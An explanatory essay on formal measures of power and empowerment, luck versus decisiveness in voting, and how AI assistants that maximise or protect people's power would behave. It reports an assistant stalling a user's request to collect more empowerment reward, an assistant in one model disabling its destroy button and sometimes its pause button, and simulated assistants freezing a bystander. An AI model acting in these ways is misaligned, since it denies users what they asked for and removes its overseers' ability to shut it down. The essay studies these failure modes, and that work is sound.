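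The junction example makes the loss look larger than it usually is. A couple who marry can still change jobs or move house, but the traveller in A can do nothing because the example includes only the journey. Suppose the traveller also owns a shop and can put it into any of eight arrangements at every step, from any location. The shop adds 3 bits of empowerment, so going to A with no road back reduces the total from 5 bits to 3. Without the shop, the total would fall from 2 bits to zero.

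To show this, a measure has to reflect how many options the agent has lost. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a measure based only on whether the agent can return to an earlier state gives the same result for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Total reachability gives different results for the two cases.

One might also reply that commitments create options. A treaty may allow both sides to spend less on weapons, and a bridge lets people reach the other bank. Whether the measures reflect this depends on how many steps ahead they cover. Suppose that A has no road back to J but has one-way roads to four villages that cannot be reached any other way. When the traveller moves from J to A, its one-step empowerment rises from 2 bits to log₂ 5, about 2.32 bits. Its two-step empowerment falls from 3 bits to 2.32 bits, because the traveller could already reach all four villages from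 J by going through A.

This is true of deterministic worlds in general. Given enough time, the traveller could already reach from J anything it can reach from A, so going to A can reduce the places it can reach in the long run but never add to them. A discounted measure can still show a gain, because it gives more weight to places that are now closer. Without discounting, an agent's long-run options can grow only if something was uncertain beforehand. If the other side might have refused to sign the treaty, a government may be able to do more after the signing than it could count on before, but part of that increase comes from the other side's decision.

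## Whether getting what one wants shows power or luck

A traveller who wants to be in A can end up there without doing anything to bring it about. Heitzig and Potham's axiom C3 sets a person's capability at 1 in any state that satisfies their goal, however they came to be in it. A measure that counts attained goals as power may therefore also count luck. Political scientists face the same problem when they judge people's power by how often those people get their way.

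### Success, luck and decisiveness

In *Is it Better to be Powerful or Lucky?* (1980), Brian Barry divided success into two parts:

success = luck + decisiveness.

Luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness is how much that probability rises if you try. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) illustrates the difference with Mexico and Costa Rica. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico will get what it wants more often, which makes it luckier but not more powerful.

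In a simple example, Ann, Ben and Carol decide on proposals by majority vote, and all eight combinations of their votes are equally likely. Whether Ann gets the outcome she votes for depends on how the other two vote.

| Ben and Carol | Probability | Does Ann get the result she voted for? | Would changing her vote change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both vote as she does | 1/4 | Yes | No |
| One votes each way | 1/2 | Yes | Yes |
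| Both vote against her | 1/4 | No | No |

Ann's success is 3/4, because she gets her way in the first two cases. Her decisiveness is 1/2, because her vote determines the result only in the second case, so the remaining 1/4 of her success is luck.

*Success versus decisiveness* (2004) generalises this calculation. A voter is successful if the result matches their vote. A successful voter is decisive if voting the other way would have changed the result, and lucky otherwise. With these definitions, Barry's equation holds for any voting rule and any probabilities. In *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations*, Laruelle and Valenciano (2005) argue that calculating success or decisiveness requires both the voting rule and the voters' behaviour.

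To see why behaviour matters, suppose that Ben and Carol each agree with Ann 90% of the time, independently of one another. Her success is then 0.99 and her decisiveness 0.18. If they each agree with her only 10% of the time, her success falls to 0.19, but her decisiveness is still 0.18. Her vote makes a difference equally often in both cases, so the fall in her success comes entirely from luck, which drops from 0.81 to 0.01.

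Some scholars have nevertheless treated success and decisiveness as "virtually identical". They relied on a formula that holds when all combinations of votes are equally likely:

2 × success = 1 + decisiveness.

In the first example, both sides equal 3/2. But *Success versus decisiveness* proves that the formula holds for every voting rule only if all combinations of votes are equally likely. If Ann, Ben and Carol always agree, for example, each has a success of 1 and a decisiveness of 0.

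Researchers who study real institutions therefore have to do more than count victories. Selck and Steunenberg (2004), in *Between Power and Luck*, asked whether the European Parliament got what it wanted through its own power or because other EU bodies held similar positions. They compared the Parliament's positions with the outcomes that several models of EU lawmaking predicted. They concluded that the Parliament had been rather influential under co-decision, a procedure that requires its agreement, but also lucky.

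Decisiveness can also understate power. Suppose a proposal now needs all three votes, and Ann votes against it. The proposal is certain to fail, so her success is 1. But her vote is decisive only if Ben and Carol both vote in favour, which has a probability of 1/4. The equation counts the other 3/4 as luck, although Ann didn't need luck, because her veto would have worked whatever the others did.

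Barry's definition of power works better here. He thought an actor has more power the more opposition they can overcome, and nobody can overcome Ann's veto. This resembles Levinstein and Rushing's goal robust power, which also keeps the goal fixed and varies the obstacles. Ann's veto is power even if her friends never force her to rely on it, but a run of victories that depends on their votes is not.

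### Luck with and without acting

Barry defined luck as getting what you want without trying, but in the voting table Ann always votes. *On the Measurement of Success and Satisfaction* (van den Brink and Steffen, 2012) points out that later writers changed Barry's definition without noticing. The change affects the numbers. Suppose a tied vote means that a proposal fails. If Ann supports a proposal, its chance of passing is 1/4 if she stays at home and 3/4 if she votes. If she opposes it, its chance of failing is 3/4 either way. On average, then, she gets what she wants half the time without trying, and voting adds only 1/4 to her chance.

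Ann's success is 3/4 under both sets of definitions, but they divide it differently between luck and decisiveness. Barry's original definitions give 1/2 for luck and 1/4 for decisiveness, while the later ones give 1/4 for luck and 1/2 for decisiveness. The original definitions compare voting with staying at home, and the later ones compare voting one way with voting the other. How much of a person's success counts as luck therefore depends on what we imagine them doing instead.

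Van den Brink and Steffen distinguish "brute good luck", where someone gets what they want without acting, from "action luck", where they act and get it but their action wasn't decisive. For example, someone who wants to be rich has brute good luck if a seagull drops a diamond into their lap while they are lying on a beach. Their desire is satisfied, but they haven't succeeded at anything, because they didn't attempt anything.

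Brute luck can also arise in ordinary institutions. Suppose an application goes to three officials in turn, and any of them can end the process by refusing it. Each official is equally likely to favour or oppose it. The first and last officials both get what they want 5/8 of the time. The first has to act on every application. The last receives only 1/4 of the applications, and her decision gets her what she wants on all of those. She gets what she wants in another 3/8 of cases because a colleague refuses an application that she would have refused too.

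The travellers who arrive in A can be sorted in the same way. One who walks there from J is decisive, and one who is carried there asleep has brute good luck. One who walks there while a gatekeeper stands ready to push it down the same road has action luck. "Luck" is an odd word for the last case, since the traveller went where it wanted for its own reasons. *Success versus decisiveness* suggests that "irrelevance" might be a better term. It fits the gatekeeper case well, because the traveller's choice affected how it got to A but not whether it ended up there.

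### POWER where there is nothing to choose

Turner and colleagues' measure, POWER, already includes a correction for luck. It subtracts the reward of the present state, because the agent has no control over being there. But a traveller in A has no control over its later rewards either, and these still count towards its POWER. If γ = 0.9 and rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the traveller's average optimal value is 5, of which 0.5 comes from the present step. Subtracting that leaves 4.5, and rescaling by (1−γ)/γ gives a POWER of 0.5.

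The score is the same if the traveller never had a choice. Suppose there is also a landing stage, K, where every action puts the traveller on a boat to A. With independent uniform rewards, the POWER of K is 0.5, the same as that of A, while the POWER of J is 0.8. J scores higher because the traveller can choose where to go from there, but K still scores above zero.

If we know that the traveller wants to be in A, the difference between J and K disappears. The optimal value is 9 at both, since the reward of 1 per step begins one step later. Neither place has any reward of its own to subtract, so both have a POWER of 1:

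POWER of J = POWER of K = (0.1/0.9) × (9 − 0) = 1.

In A, the optimal value is 10 and the present reward is 1, so POWER is again 1, the maximum, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. An agent with no choices can therefore score the maximum at the landing stage as well as in terminal states. When the goal is fixed, POWER measures how well the traveller will do, which is the same whether the traveller walks or has no alternative to the boat.

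A similar problem affects Dowding's definition of power, which Lukes and Haglund quote. He defines it as the probability of getting what you want if you act, taken over all possible preferences of everyone else. This prevents helpful friends from making a person look powerful. But a person without a vote will get the result they want half the time if the others are equally likely to decide either way. So this definition would give a person with no influence a power of 1/2, the same as the traveller's POWER in A.

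A defender of POWER can reply that it doesn't matter where the scale starts, because Turner and colleagues treat seeking power as relative. An agent seeks power by going to a state with more POWER than another. This reply works when rewards are independent and uniform, because every terminal state then has the same POWER of 1/2, but it fails for less even distributions. If the traveller has a 90% chance of wanting A and a 10% chance of wanting B, POWER is 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B. The traveller has no choices in either town, so the difference reflects only which town it is more likely to want.

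### Subtracting what the agent would get anyway

A possible remedy is to subtract what the agent would get from a policy that ignores its goal. Turner and colleagues calculate this amount in an appendix, where they define a version of POWER for agents that do not act optimally. They note that an agent that chooses at random, whatever its goal, gets the average reward of a single state, which is 1/2 when rewards are uniformly distributed. Any other policy that ignores the goal gets the same amount, since every state it visits has an average reward of 1/2.

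Subtracting this baseline leaves 0.3 at J and zero at both A and K. The same subtraction works for voting. If Ann had no vote, she would get the result she wanted half the time. Subtracting 1/2 from her success of 3/4 leaves 1/4, which is half her decisiveness. The formula relating success to decisiveness means that the remainder is always half of decisiveness when all combinations of votes are equally likely.

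The remedy correctly gives agents with no choices a score of zero. But it subtracts the same 1/2 from every state's score, so the differences between states don't change, and the traveller still loses 0.3 by going from J to A. Removing luck from the measure therefore doesn't resolve the complaint that an agent loses power by getting what it wants.

If the goals are not evenly spread, the result also depends on which policy we subtract. The table gives the results when the traveller is certain to want A, with γ = 0.9.

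| | J | K | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| POWER | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Less the result of choosing actions at random | 0.68 | 0 | 0 |
| Less the result of staying at J whenever possible | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Less the result of always taking the road to A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With either of the first two baselines, the measure can distinguish the junction from the landing stage even though the goal is fixed. The third baseline removes the distinction. Subtracting the result of its policy is fair, even though the policy suits the traveller so well, because it ignores the traveller's goal as much as the others do. It would take the same road whatever the traveller wanted.

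We could avoid an arbitrary choice of baseline by always subtracting the best result an agent could get without knowing its own goal. With independent uniform rewards, this baseline is 1/2, as before. If the traveller is certain to want A, the baseline is 1, so J scores zero. The score then measures how much the agent gains by being able to fit its actions to its goal, and an agent with only one possible goal gains nothing. Kreps's formula likewise gives flexibility no value for someone who already knows their taste. This baseline suits an onlooker who is unsure of the goal, but it can't show that one determined traveller took the road by choice.

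Another assumption is that the agent knows how to get what it wants. Turner and colleagues observe that some policy would lead their reader to pick a winning lottery ticket, but that it seems wrong to say the reader has the power to win. They describe an agent in an environment with five destinations, two of which it could reach only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. If rewards are uniformly distributed and the agent is very patient, its POWER is 5/6 when it can reach all five. If we count only what it knows how to do, the value is 3/4 when it knows the way to the other three, and 1/2 when it knows nothing and acts at random.

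Suppose the roads at J have no signs, and the traveller picks one at random. One time in three it will arrive in A. When it does, its choice was decisive in the sense used for voting, because a different choice would have taken it somewhere else. Dahl's M, which compares the outcome of an act with the outcome of not acting, also gives it full credit for taking the road. Yet it arrived by luck. If we use its actual policy, its POWER is 1/2, and subtracting the baseline leaves zero. Measuring success over many goals therefore has the advantage of showing that such a traveller does no better than chance, even though its choice always affects where it ends up.

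### Getting one's way without acting

Removing luck seems less clearly an improvement when people get what they want without acting, but "luck" seems the wrong description. Dowding thought that some groups are "systematically lucky", because the structure of society gives them what they want without their acting. His main example is capitalists. Governments that want to win elections cannot risk the costs of moving to socialism, so capitalists keep the system they prefer even if they never intervene in politics. In Dowding's view, a challenge to their interests would show whether they were powerful or only lucky, because they could respond only if they were powerful.

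Lukes and Haglund reject this description. A government's chances of re-election depend on the economy, which depends on what capitalists do, so capitalists can constrain politicians just by running their businesses. Lukes and Haglund add that a single match between someone's interests and an outcome may be luck, as when someone wins a lottery, but a match that keeps recurring cannot plausibly be due to chance alone. They also note that Scandinavia's social democratic history produced different welfare provision and a different distribution of income from those in other countries, which suggests to them that capitalists' power depends on political choices and isn't just good fortune.

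When a group keeps getting what it wants, there must be a reason, but the reason need not be the group's power. The boat from K always goes to A, so a passenger who wants to go to A always gets what he wants. But the boat would still go to A if he wanted to go to B. To tell whether capitalists have influence, we therefore need to know what would happen if they wanted something else. If governments would change their policies to match, capitalists have influence even when they do nothing. If governments would keep the same policies, capitalists benefit from a system that happens to suit them.

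In work published in 1982 and 1985, Amartya Sen distinguished "procedural control" from "effective power". A person has procedural control if they operate the controls themselves, and effective power if things reliably turn out as they would choose, even if someone else operates the controls. A patient under anaesthetic can do nothing, but if the surgeon follows her wishes, what happens to her still depends on what she wants. If the surgeon began to ignore those wishes, many people would think she had lost something important, even if the operation happened to go exactly as she would have chosen.

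We can represent effective power at the junction by giving the traveller a driver who knows where it wants to go and takes it there, while the traveller does nothing. Suppose the traveller is equally likely to want A, B or C. The next table compares this passenger with a traveller who walks from J and one who boards the boat at K. The second column subtracts the chance of success if the traveller chose its own actions at random, with the walker picking one of the three roads. The third subtracts the chance of success if the traveller, or the driver on its behalf, pursued a goal drawn separately at random.

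| | Chance of getting what it wants | Less the result of random actions | Less the result of pursuing a random goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks from J | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Has a driver who knows its goal | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Takes the boat from K | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The baseline in the second column removes effective power along with luck. The passenger's actions make no difference, so it would do equally well by acting at random and scores zero. The baseline in the third column breaks the link between the traveller's goal and what happens, as well as the link between its actions and what happens. With this baseline, the passenger scores as high as the walker, and the traveller on the boat still scores zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' estimate of goal revelation also compares people's success at their own goals with their success at random ones.

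The passenger's empowerment and directed information are both zero bits, because both depend only on the effects of the passenger's actions. Goal revelation is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, because an onlooker can tell from the destination where the passenger wanted to go. Goal revelation normally cannot exceed directed information, but the proof assumes that a person's goal affects the world only through their own actions, and here it also affects what the driver does. As in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example of the swapped interface, goal revelation would still be 1.58 bits if a malicious driver always took the passenger to a wrong town, as long as each of the three goals led to a different town. The value in the third column would then be −1/3, because the passenger would do better with a driver who was serving someone else.

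Heitzig and Potham's individual power can also capture effective power if the model lets the driver respond to the passenger's goal. If there are three goals, each to be in a different town, and ζ = 2 with no discounting, the passenger scores log₂ 3 bits and the traveller on the boat scores zero. A boat that went to a random town would give the traveller a 1/3 chance of attaining each goal, and a score of about −1.58 bits. So a measure can give full credit for attained goals without rewarding luck if it covers many goals that exclude one another, because a traveller carried to A attains one goal at the expense of the other two. The measure rewards luck if we look only at the goal the traveller has, or if many goals on the list describe the same place.

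The original form of POWER cannot represent the driver, because nothing in an MDP can respond to a goal that the agent has not acted on. In a post written under Turner's mentorship, Stavrianos extends POWER to games with several players, whose actions may depend on one another's goals. A player's power is the highest reward they can expect, averaged over their possible goals, given how the others behave. It is greatest when a team asks a member what they want and then does it perfectly, so the passenger would get the maximum score.

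But in this version, other players' mistakes also add to a player's power. Stavrianos considers a chess game between two beginners, in which either could easily win by playing optimally. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, each has a power of 1, although only one of them can win. He proves that in games where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, their powers add up to more than that total unless everyone is responding optimally to everyone else. If both beginners become perfect players, the sum of their powers falls from 2 to 0, because neither makes mistakes that the other can exploit. A beginner with a power of 1 against another beginner may have very little against a grandmaster.

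Barry's test, which measures how much opposition a player can overcome, would expose this weakness and distinguish the passenger from the walker. If the driver stopped caring about the passenger's wishes and was equally likely to drive to any of the three towns, the passenger's chance of getting what it wanted would fall from 1 to 1/3, while the walker's would stay at 1. Someone who thinks power must not depend on other people's goodwill will therefore say that only the walker has power.

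We can accept Sen's distinction without choosing between the two. The passenger has effective power as long as the driver is loyal, which matters to anyone who cares whether people's lives go as they wish. The walker also has procedural control, which protects the walker's effective power if other people's attitudes change. The value of that protection depends on how likely those attitudes are to change, and a measure that treats the driver's present behaviour as a fixed part of the map omits this value.

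## What happens when an AI system maximises, protects or limits each measure

If an AI system is driving, with instructions to keep people's power high, where they end up depends partly on the formula its designers chose to measure power. We can therefore judge a definition of power by the conduct it encourages, as well as by how well it matches the ordinary meaning of the word. A formula that describes the traveller in A reasonably well may still be a bad one to build into an AI system that controls the roads.

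### Agents that want power only as a means

Most agents do not aim at any measure of power, but power helps them achieve their goals. Turner and colleagues' theorems are about such agents. The theorems could seem reassuring, because if keeping options open serves most goals, most agents should avoid irreversible acts.

A small tree shows why this doesn't follow. An agent starts at the root and moves along the branches to a leaf, where it stays for ever. The left branch ends in a single leaf, while the right branch leads to a fork with three leaves. Only the leaves carry reward, each is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, and the agent is patient enough to take an extra step to reach it. The agent therefore goes right for three goals out of four, but whichever way it goes, it ends at a leaf with no options left.

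With uniform random rewards for the leaves and γ close to 1, POWER is 4/5 at the root, 3/4 at the fork and 1/2 at every leaf. Going right leads to more POWER than going left, but an agent that goes right still loses POWER at both steps. The traveller at the junction also gives up POWER under most goals. If its favourite place is equally likely to be J, A, B or C, the traveller leaves J for good in three cases out of four.

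Agents with ordinary goals don't always choose the option with more POWER either. Turner and colleagues prove this with an example in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while another leads to a POWER of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3.

A map with three places in a row, X, Y and Z, gives the same figures. One-way roads lead from X to Y and from Y to Z, and a very patient traveller can stay in any of the three for as long as it likes. It must first go either to X or straight to Y. X has a POWER of 3/4, the expected value of the best of three random rewards, because all three places are available from there. Y has a POWER of 2/3 because only Y and Z are available from it. But the traveller goes to X only if X is its favourite, since going through X would delay it in reaching Y or Z. Turner and colleagues describe seeking POWER in such cases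 as a detour.

An agent whose reward was POWER itself would go to X and stay there. At the junction, it would never leave J. Suppose that the traveller wants to be in A, but its designers add b times its current POWER to its reward at each step. With γ = 0.9,

value of going to A = 9 + 5.3b

value of staying at J = 8b.

The traveller goes to A if b is less than about 3.3, and otherwise stays at J for ever. A small bonus for keeping options open has no effect on this journey, and a large one prevents the traveller from getting what it wants. An agent that values power only as a means avoids this problem, because it gives up its options once they have served their purpose.

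### Assistants that keep a person's options open

Heitzig and Potham want AI systems to value people's power for its own sake. In the 2025 version of their measure, they list the behaviour they want beside the part of the formula that encourages it. For example, they want an assistant to make binding promises about how it will respond to people. They therefore calculate people's choices as if everyone expected the worst action the assistant has not ruled out, so the assistant can raise people's power by ruling actions out. They write that they chose this assumption for the incentive it creates, not because it is realistic.

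An assistant that values unused options has a reason to delay when somebody wants to use one. Suppose an assistant controls the roads from J, and its reward at each step is the traveller's empowerment. The traveller asks to go to A. If the assistant opens the road now, its reward will be 0 bits at every later step. If it waits one step first, it will get 2 bits before its reward drops to 0. Waiting therefore gives more reward, and the same will be true at the next step.

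If the assistant is never going to open the road, the traveller cannot get from J to A, and so does not really have 2 bits of empowerment at J. Heitzig and Potham use similar reasoning to argue that their assistant would eventually obey. Delaying an irreversible act gives the person longer to change their mind, but if the assistant never obeyed, the person could never attain the goal.

This gives the assistant a good reason to promise that it will obey later, but less reason to keep the promise. If there is one possible goal for each town, every town scores 0 bits of individual power, so the assistant gains nothing by taking the traveller to A instead of B. An assistant that reconsidered at every step would need some way to bind itself to its promise.

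Heitzig and Potham's worked example includes such a commitment. A person wants the assistant to do one of two things and presses the wrong button with probability ε each time. The assistant first commits itself to acting after k matching inputs, which means one order and k − 1 confirmations. If any input disagrees with the others, the person has to start again. The person's capability for their goal is

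γᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ / (1 − γᵏ(1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ)).

The numerator contains the probability that every input is right, and the denominator allows for starting again. The table gives the results for γ = 0.99 and an error rate of 10%.

| Inputs required | All right | All wrong | Start again | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.891 |
| 2 | 81% | 1% | 18% | 0.964 |
| 3 | 72.9% | 0.1% | 27% | 0.958 |
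| 4 | 65.6% | 0.01% | 34.4% | 0.941 |

The best choice is to require two inputs, so the assistant asks for one confirmation and then obeys. This raises the person's eventual chance of getting what they want from 90% to about 98.8%, but adds a short delay. With an error rate of 1%, the assistant would obey the first order, and with 30% it would require three inputs. At 49% it would require only one again, because people would so often fail to confirm an order they had meant. It would also obey the first order if γ were 0.9 and the error rate 10%, because the person would then care more about the delay.

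This is sensible protection against mistakes, but it doesn't show how long a patient assistant would delay somebody who hasn't made one. Heitzig and Potham make the assistant in the example completely impatient. It considers only the person's power at the start of the exchange, so it has no reason to prolong the exchange to extend the power the person has during it.

They reach a similar conclusion about an assistant's own off switch. In a model with a pause button and a destroy button, the assistant usually disables the destroy button, because losing its help would permanently reduce people's power. It usually leaves the pause button working, because a pause reduces their power only temporarily, but it can disable this button too if it predicts that people will use it too often or rely heavily on its help. An assistant that protects people from irreversible losses of power may therefore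 prevent them from destroying it, even though many people would want to keep that decision for themselves.

Counting options also affects how many an assistant would offer. An assistant that maximised empowerment would offer as many as possible, whereas Heitzig and Potham's would stop when longer menus caused too many mistakes. Suppose a person picks the item they want from a menu of two 95% of the time. Under the model of human error that Heitzig and Potham use, with ζ = 2 and no discounting, the highest-scoring menu for this person has 18 items. It scores 2.33 bits, compared with 0.85 for the menu of two, although the person gets what they want only about 53% of the time. So even a measure based on the chance of attaining goals can give a wide choice a higher score than a reliable one.

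### Influence over things nobody wants

Unlike Heitzig and Potham's measure, empowerment does not take goals into account. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example in which this leads an assistant to give a person useless controls. The person has three steps in which to act, and the assistant chooses which of two sets of controls will work. The first is a board of seven switches that affect nothing the person could want. The second lets the person go to any of four places, which are their four possible goals.

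With the board, the person can flip one of the seven switches or do nothing at each step, which gives eight choices, or 3 bits per step and 9 bits over three steps. With the second set of controls, the person can go to one of four places at any of three times, or not go at all, which gives 13 possible courses of events, or about 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore connects the board, and the person cannot attain any of their goals. With the second set of controls, they could have attained whichever goal they had.

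The gap widens with time. Over 30 steps, the board gives 90 bits of empowerment and the useful controls give log₂ 121, or about 6.92 bits. The difference arises because empowerment counts every distinguishable result equally, although only a few matter to the person. Lost options play no part, since every move on the board is reversible.

The switches are useless only because the researchers left them off the list of goals. Someone who wanted a certain pattern of switches would find the board useful, so an assistant built on capabilities is only as good as its list. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that such an assistant could also exploit the choice of list, and they do not claim that either measure is a safe objective by itself. An assistant that maximises empowerment needs no list, but it can increase its score simply by finding more things for people to change.

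### Experiments with assistants

Researchers have now tested assistants designed to empower their users with people as well as in simulations. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to suggest code while someone writes a program. Coding assistants often write a long block that starts well but then make a wrong assumption, so the programmer has to find and fix the mistake. The researchers wanted an assistant that would write the obvious parts and stop when the programmer next had a real decision to make.

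The researchers began with programs that people had written. They cut each program at a random point and used a language model to estimate how predictable the following text was. The assistant then learned to produce the longest continuation whose estimated probability stayed above a threshold. In their terms, people have little effective empowerment when they type predictable code, because their actions carry little information about what will happen. The assistant writes that code for them, so they sooner reach a point where their choices matter.

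In a study of 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. It made 38% fewer suggestions, but people accepted them 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. Ellis and colleagues also had a language model act as a programmer solving difficult problems. Their assistants raised its success rate by an average of 192% compared with assistants trained by ordinary imitation.

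The result is encouraging, although 18 people is a small sample and the task is narrow. It also suggests a useful way to divide the work, in which the assistant uses up options that the programmer was very unlikely to choose and leaves the others open. However, the experiment gave the assistant little opportunity to delay anyone. In the researchers' model, only the programmer can finish the program, and the assistant learned from existing text instead of planning to keep the programmer's future empowerment high. We therefore can't tell from this study whether an assistant that maximised empowerment over a long period would try to prevent people from finishing.

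Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested how an assistant affects people it is not trying to help. They simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid. The user and the bystander walked towards their own goals, and boxes could block their way. They trained some assistants to maximise the user's effective empowerment over three steps, and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. They then compared the bystander's effective empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random.

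They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

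The difference between the columns was large for the two stronger assistants, but could easily be due to chance for the two weaker ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant which infers the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander to stop them. The other kind of assistant already assumes the bystander will move at random, so it has less reason to do this.

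The bystander lost empowerment in several ways. In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on that goal for the rest of the run. In another, the bystander began in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no use for that corner. This bystander was no worse off than at the start, but an assistant acting at random would sometimes have let it out.

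Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user achieved significantly less as a result. Choosing how much weight to give each person is a separate problem from measuring their power, and the researchers say it has no obvious right answer.

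These percentages measure how often the bystander lost some empowerment, not how much it lost. The simulated people also didn't adapt to what the assistant did. The experiment didn't test whether attaining a goal uses up power, because whenever the user or the bystander reached a goal, a new one appeared elsewhere on the grid. Success therefore never left anyone in the position of the traveller in A. Testing this would require people who sometimes want to do something irreversible and an assistant able to stop them.

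### Penalties for side effects

Instead of telling an AI system to increase anybody's power, designers can give it an ordinary task and penalise it for closing options along the way. Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability, from 2018, works like this. It compares the state s that the agent has brought about with a baseline state b, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing:

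penalty = average over all states y of max(reach(b, y) − reach(s, y), 0).

The maximum with zero means that the agent is penalised for making states harder to reach but not rewarded for making others easier to reach.

Suppose the traveller is a robot with the task of going to A, and the baseline is staying at J. Without discounting, all four places have a reachability of 1 from J, while from A only A does. The penalty is therefore

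(0 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3/4.

The robot has done what its designers asked, by the only route available, and gets a penalty of 3/4 out of a possible 1. If there were a road back from A, the penalty would be zero, so the penalty comes from being unable to leave A, not from completing the task. But this distinction doesn't help much when the task requires a one-way road.

In 2020 Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed a related penalty called attainable utility preservation. It replaces reachable states with a set of auxiliary goals, which need have nothing to do with the task. If Q(s, a) is the largest expected sum of discounted reward the agent can get for an auxiliary goal after taking action a in state s, then

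penalty = sum over auxiliary goals of |Q(s, a) − Q(s, do nothing)|.

If the auxiliary goals are to be at J, in A, in B and in C, and γ = 0.9, taking the road to A gives a penalty of 9 + 0.9 + 8.1 + 8.1 = 26.1. If there were a road back, the penalty would be about 3.4. The 0.9 is for the goal of being in A, which is now one step closer. Attainable utility preservation penalises gains in ability as well as losses, whereas relative reachability penalises only losses. Attainable utility preservation can therefore discourage an AI system from collecting power it doesn't need, but it also penalises the robot for progress towards its task if the task resembles an auxiliary goal.

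One reply is that a penalty needn't prevent an action, because it is weighed against the reward. Designers multiply the penalty by a weight, β, which they can make small. When γ = 0.9, being in A from the next step onwards gives the robot a total discounted reward of 9. If the relative reachability penalty applies at every step the robot spends in A, the discounted penalties total 6.75β, so the robot will go to A if β is below 4/3.

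The limit also depends on the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues recommend a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, rather than with having done nothing from the start. The robot then incurs the penalty only once, when it arrives in A, because doing nothing after that would also leave it there. The total penalty falls to 0.675β, and the robot will go to A for any β below about 13.3. The designers can therefore penalise other damage ten times as heavily without preventing the task.

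They also chose the stepwise baseline because it removes the agent's incentive to undo its own work. In one of their examples, an agent gets a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the agent compares the result with a world in which it never acted, the unbroken vase counts as a difference, so the agent may put the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

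It may also not matter that every way of doing the task incurs some penalty, as long as careless ways incur more. Suppose the robot carries a vase and can break it at any time. There are now eight states, because the robot can be in any of the four places with the vase whole or broken. If it arrives in A with the vase whole, it can still reach two of the eight, so the penalty is 6/8. If it broke the vase on the way, it can reach only one, so the penalty is 7/8. The extra 1/8 discourages it from breaking the vase.

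However, this doesn't always work when the task itself is irreversible. Suppose the vase stands at J and the robot might knock it over as it leaves. Once the robot is in A, it cannot affect the vase, so it can reach only one state whether the vase is whole or broken. The penalty is 7/8 either way, so the robot has no reason to be careful. The people who stay at J would see a difference, but the formula counts only what the robot can reach. Heitzig and Potham make a similar criticism of both penalties, which they say measure what an agent's actions close off for the agent and not for people.

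A third reply is to consider what the agent may have to do next. *Avoiding Side Effects by Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna et al., 2020) adds a reward for being able to complete possible future tasks. If the robot's next task is equally likely to be in J, A, B or C, it can do any of the four from J but only one from A, so it loses the same 3/4 as before. The advantage is that the designers now have a reason for the number, since it is the probability that the robot will be unable to do its next task. They could lower it by giving less weight to tasks they are unlikely to set.

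Rewarding future tasks can also make an agent interfere with other people. If someone is about to do something irreversible, such as eating food that a future task might need, the agent has a reason to stop them. Krakovna and colleagues dealt with this by counting only tasks that would still have been possible if the agent had followed a default policy, such as doing nothing. An assistant at J would then have no reason to stop a traveller who was going to A anyway. A system that tries to maximise the traveller's power lacks this protection unless its designers add it.

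Later work has moved from the agent's options to other people's. Heitzig and Potham describe their measure of a person's capability to achieve a goal as a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility. Yang and colleagues keep the comparison with a baseline but measure a bystander's empowerment, which they argue can reveal losses that reachability would miss. For example, if an assistant takes a bystander everywhere but ignores what the bystander does, every place remains reachable, but the bystander's actions no longer have any effect.

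Researchers have also proposed measuring harm by comparing how well off a person is when an AI system acts and when it doesn't. On that measure, an assistant that drives a willing traveller to A does no harm, while relative reachability still counts three places as lost. But to use the harm measure, the assistant has to know what is good for the traveller, a requirement that designers of goal-free measures hoped to avoid.

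### Monitoring the power people keep

Designers can also leave a measure out of the system's objective and use it only to check what the system does to people. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest this use for their lower bound on goal revelation, the one that researchers can estimate from records of use. They call it the "satisfaction floor". If p is the proportion of occasions on which people attained the goal they were pursuing, and q is the average proportion of all the listed goals that came true, then

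satisfaction floor = p log₂ (p/q) + (1 − p) log₂ ((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The bound holds if the listed goals are equally common. Unlike the floor that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate from capabilities, it allows goals to overlap and doesn't require estimating what people could have done with different goals.

Suppose a transport service takes people from J to A, B or C, and equal numbers of people want to go to each town. Every trip satisfies one of the three goals, so q is 1/3. If everyone arrives where they wanted to go, p is 1 and the floor is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. If two thirds do, the floor is 0.33 bits. If nobody does, it is 0.58 bits, which is higher than when two thirds do. A monitor therefore needs to check whether p is above or below q before treating a high floor as a sign that people are getting where they want to go.

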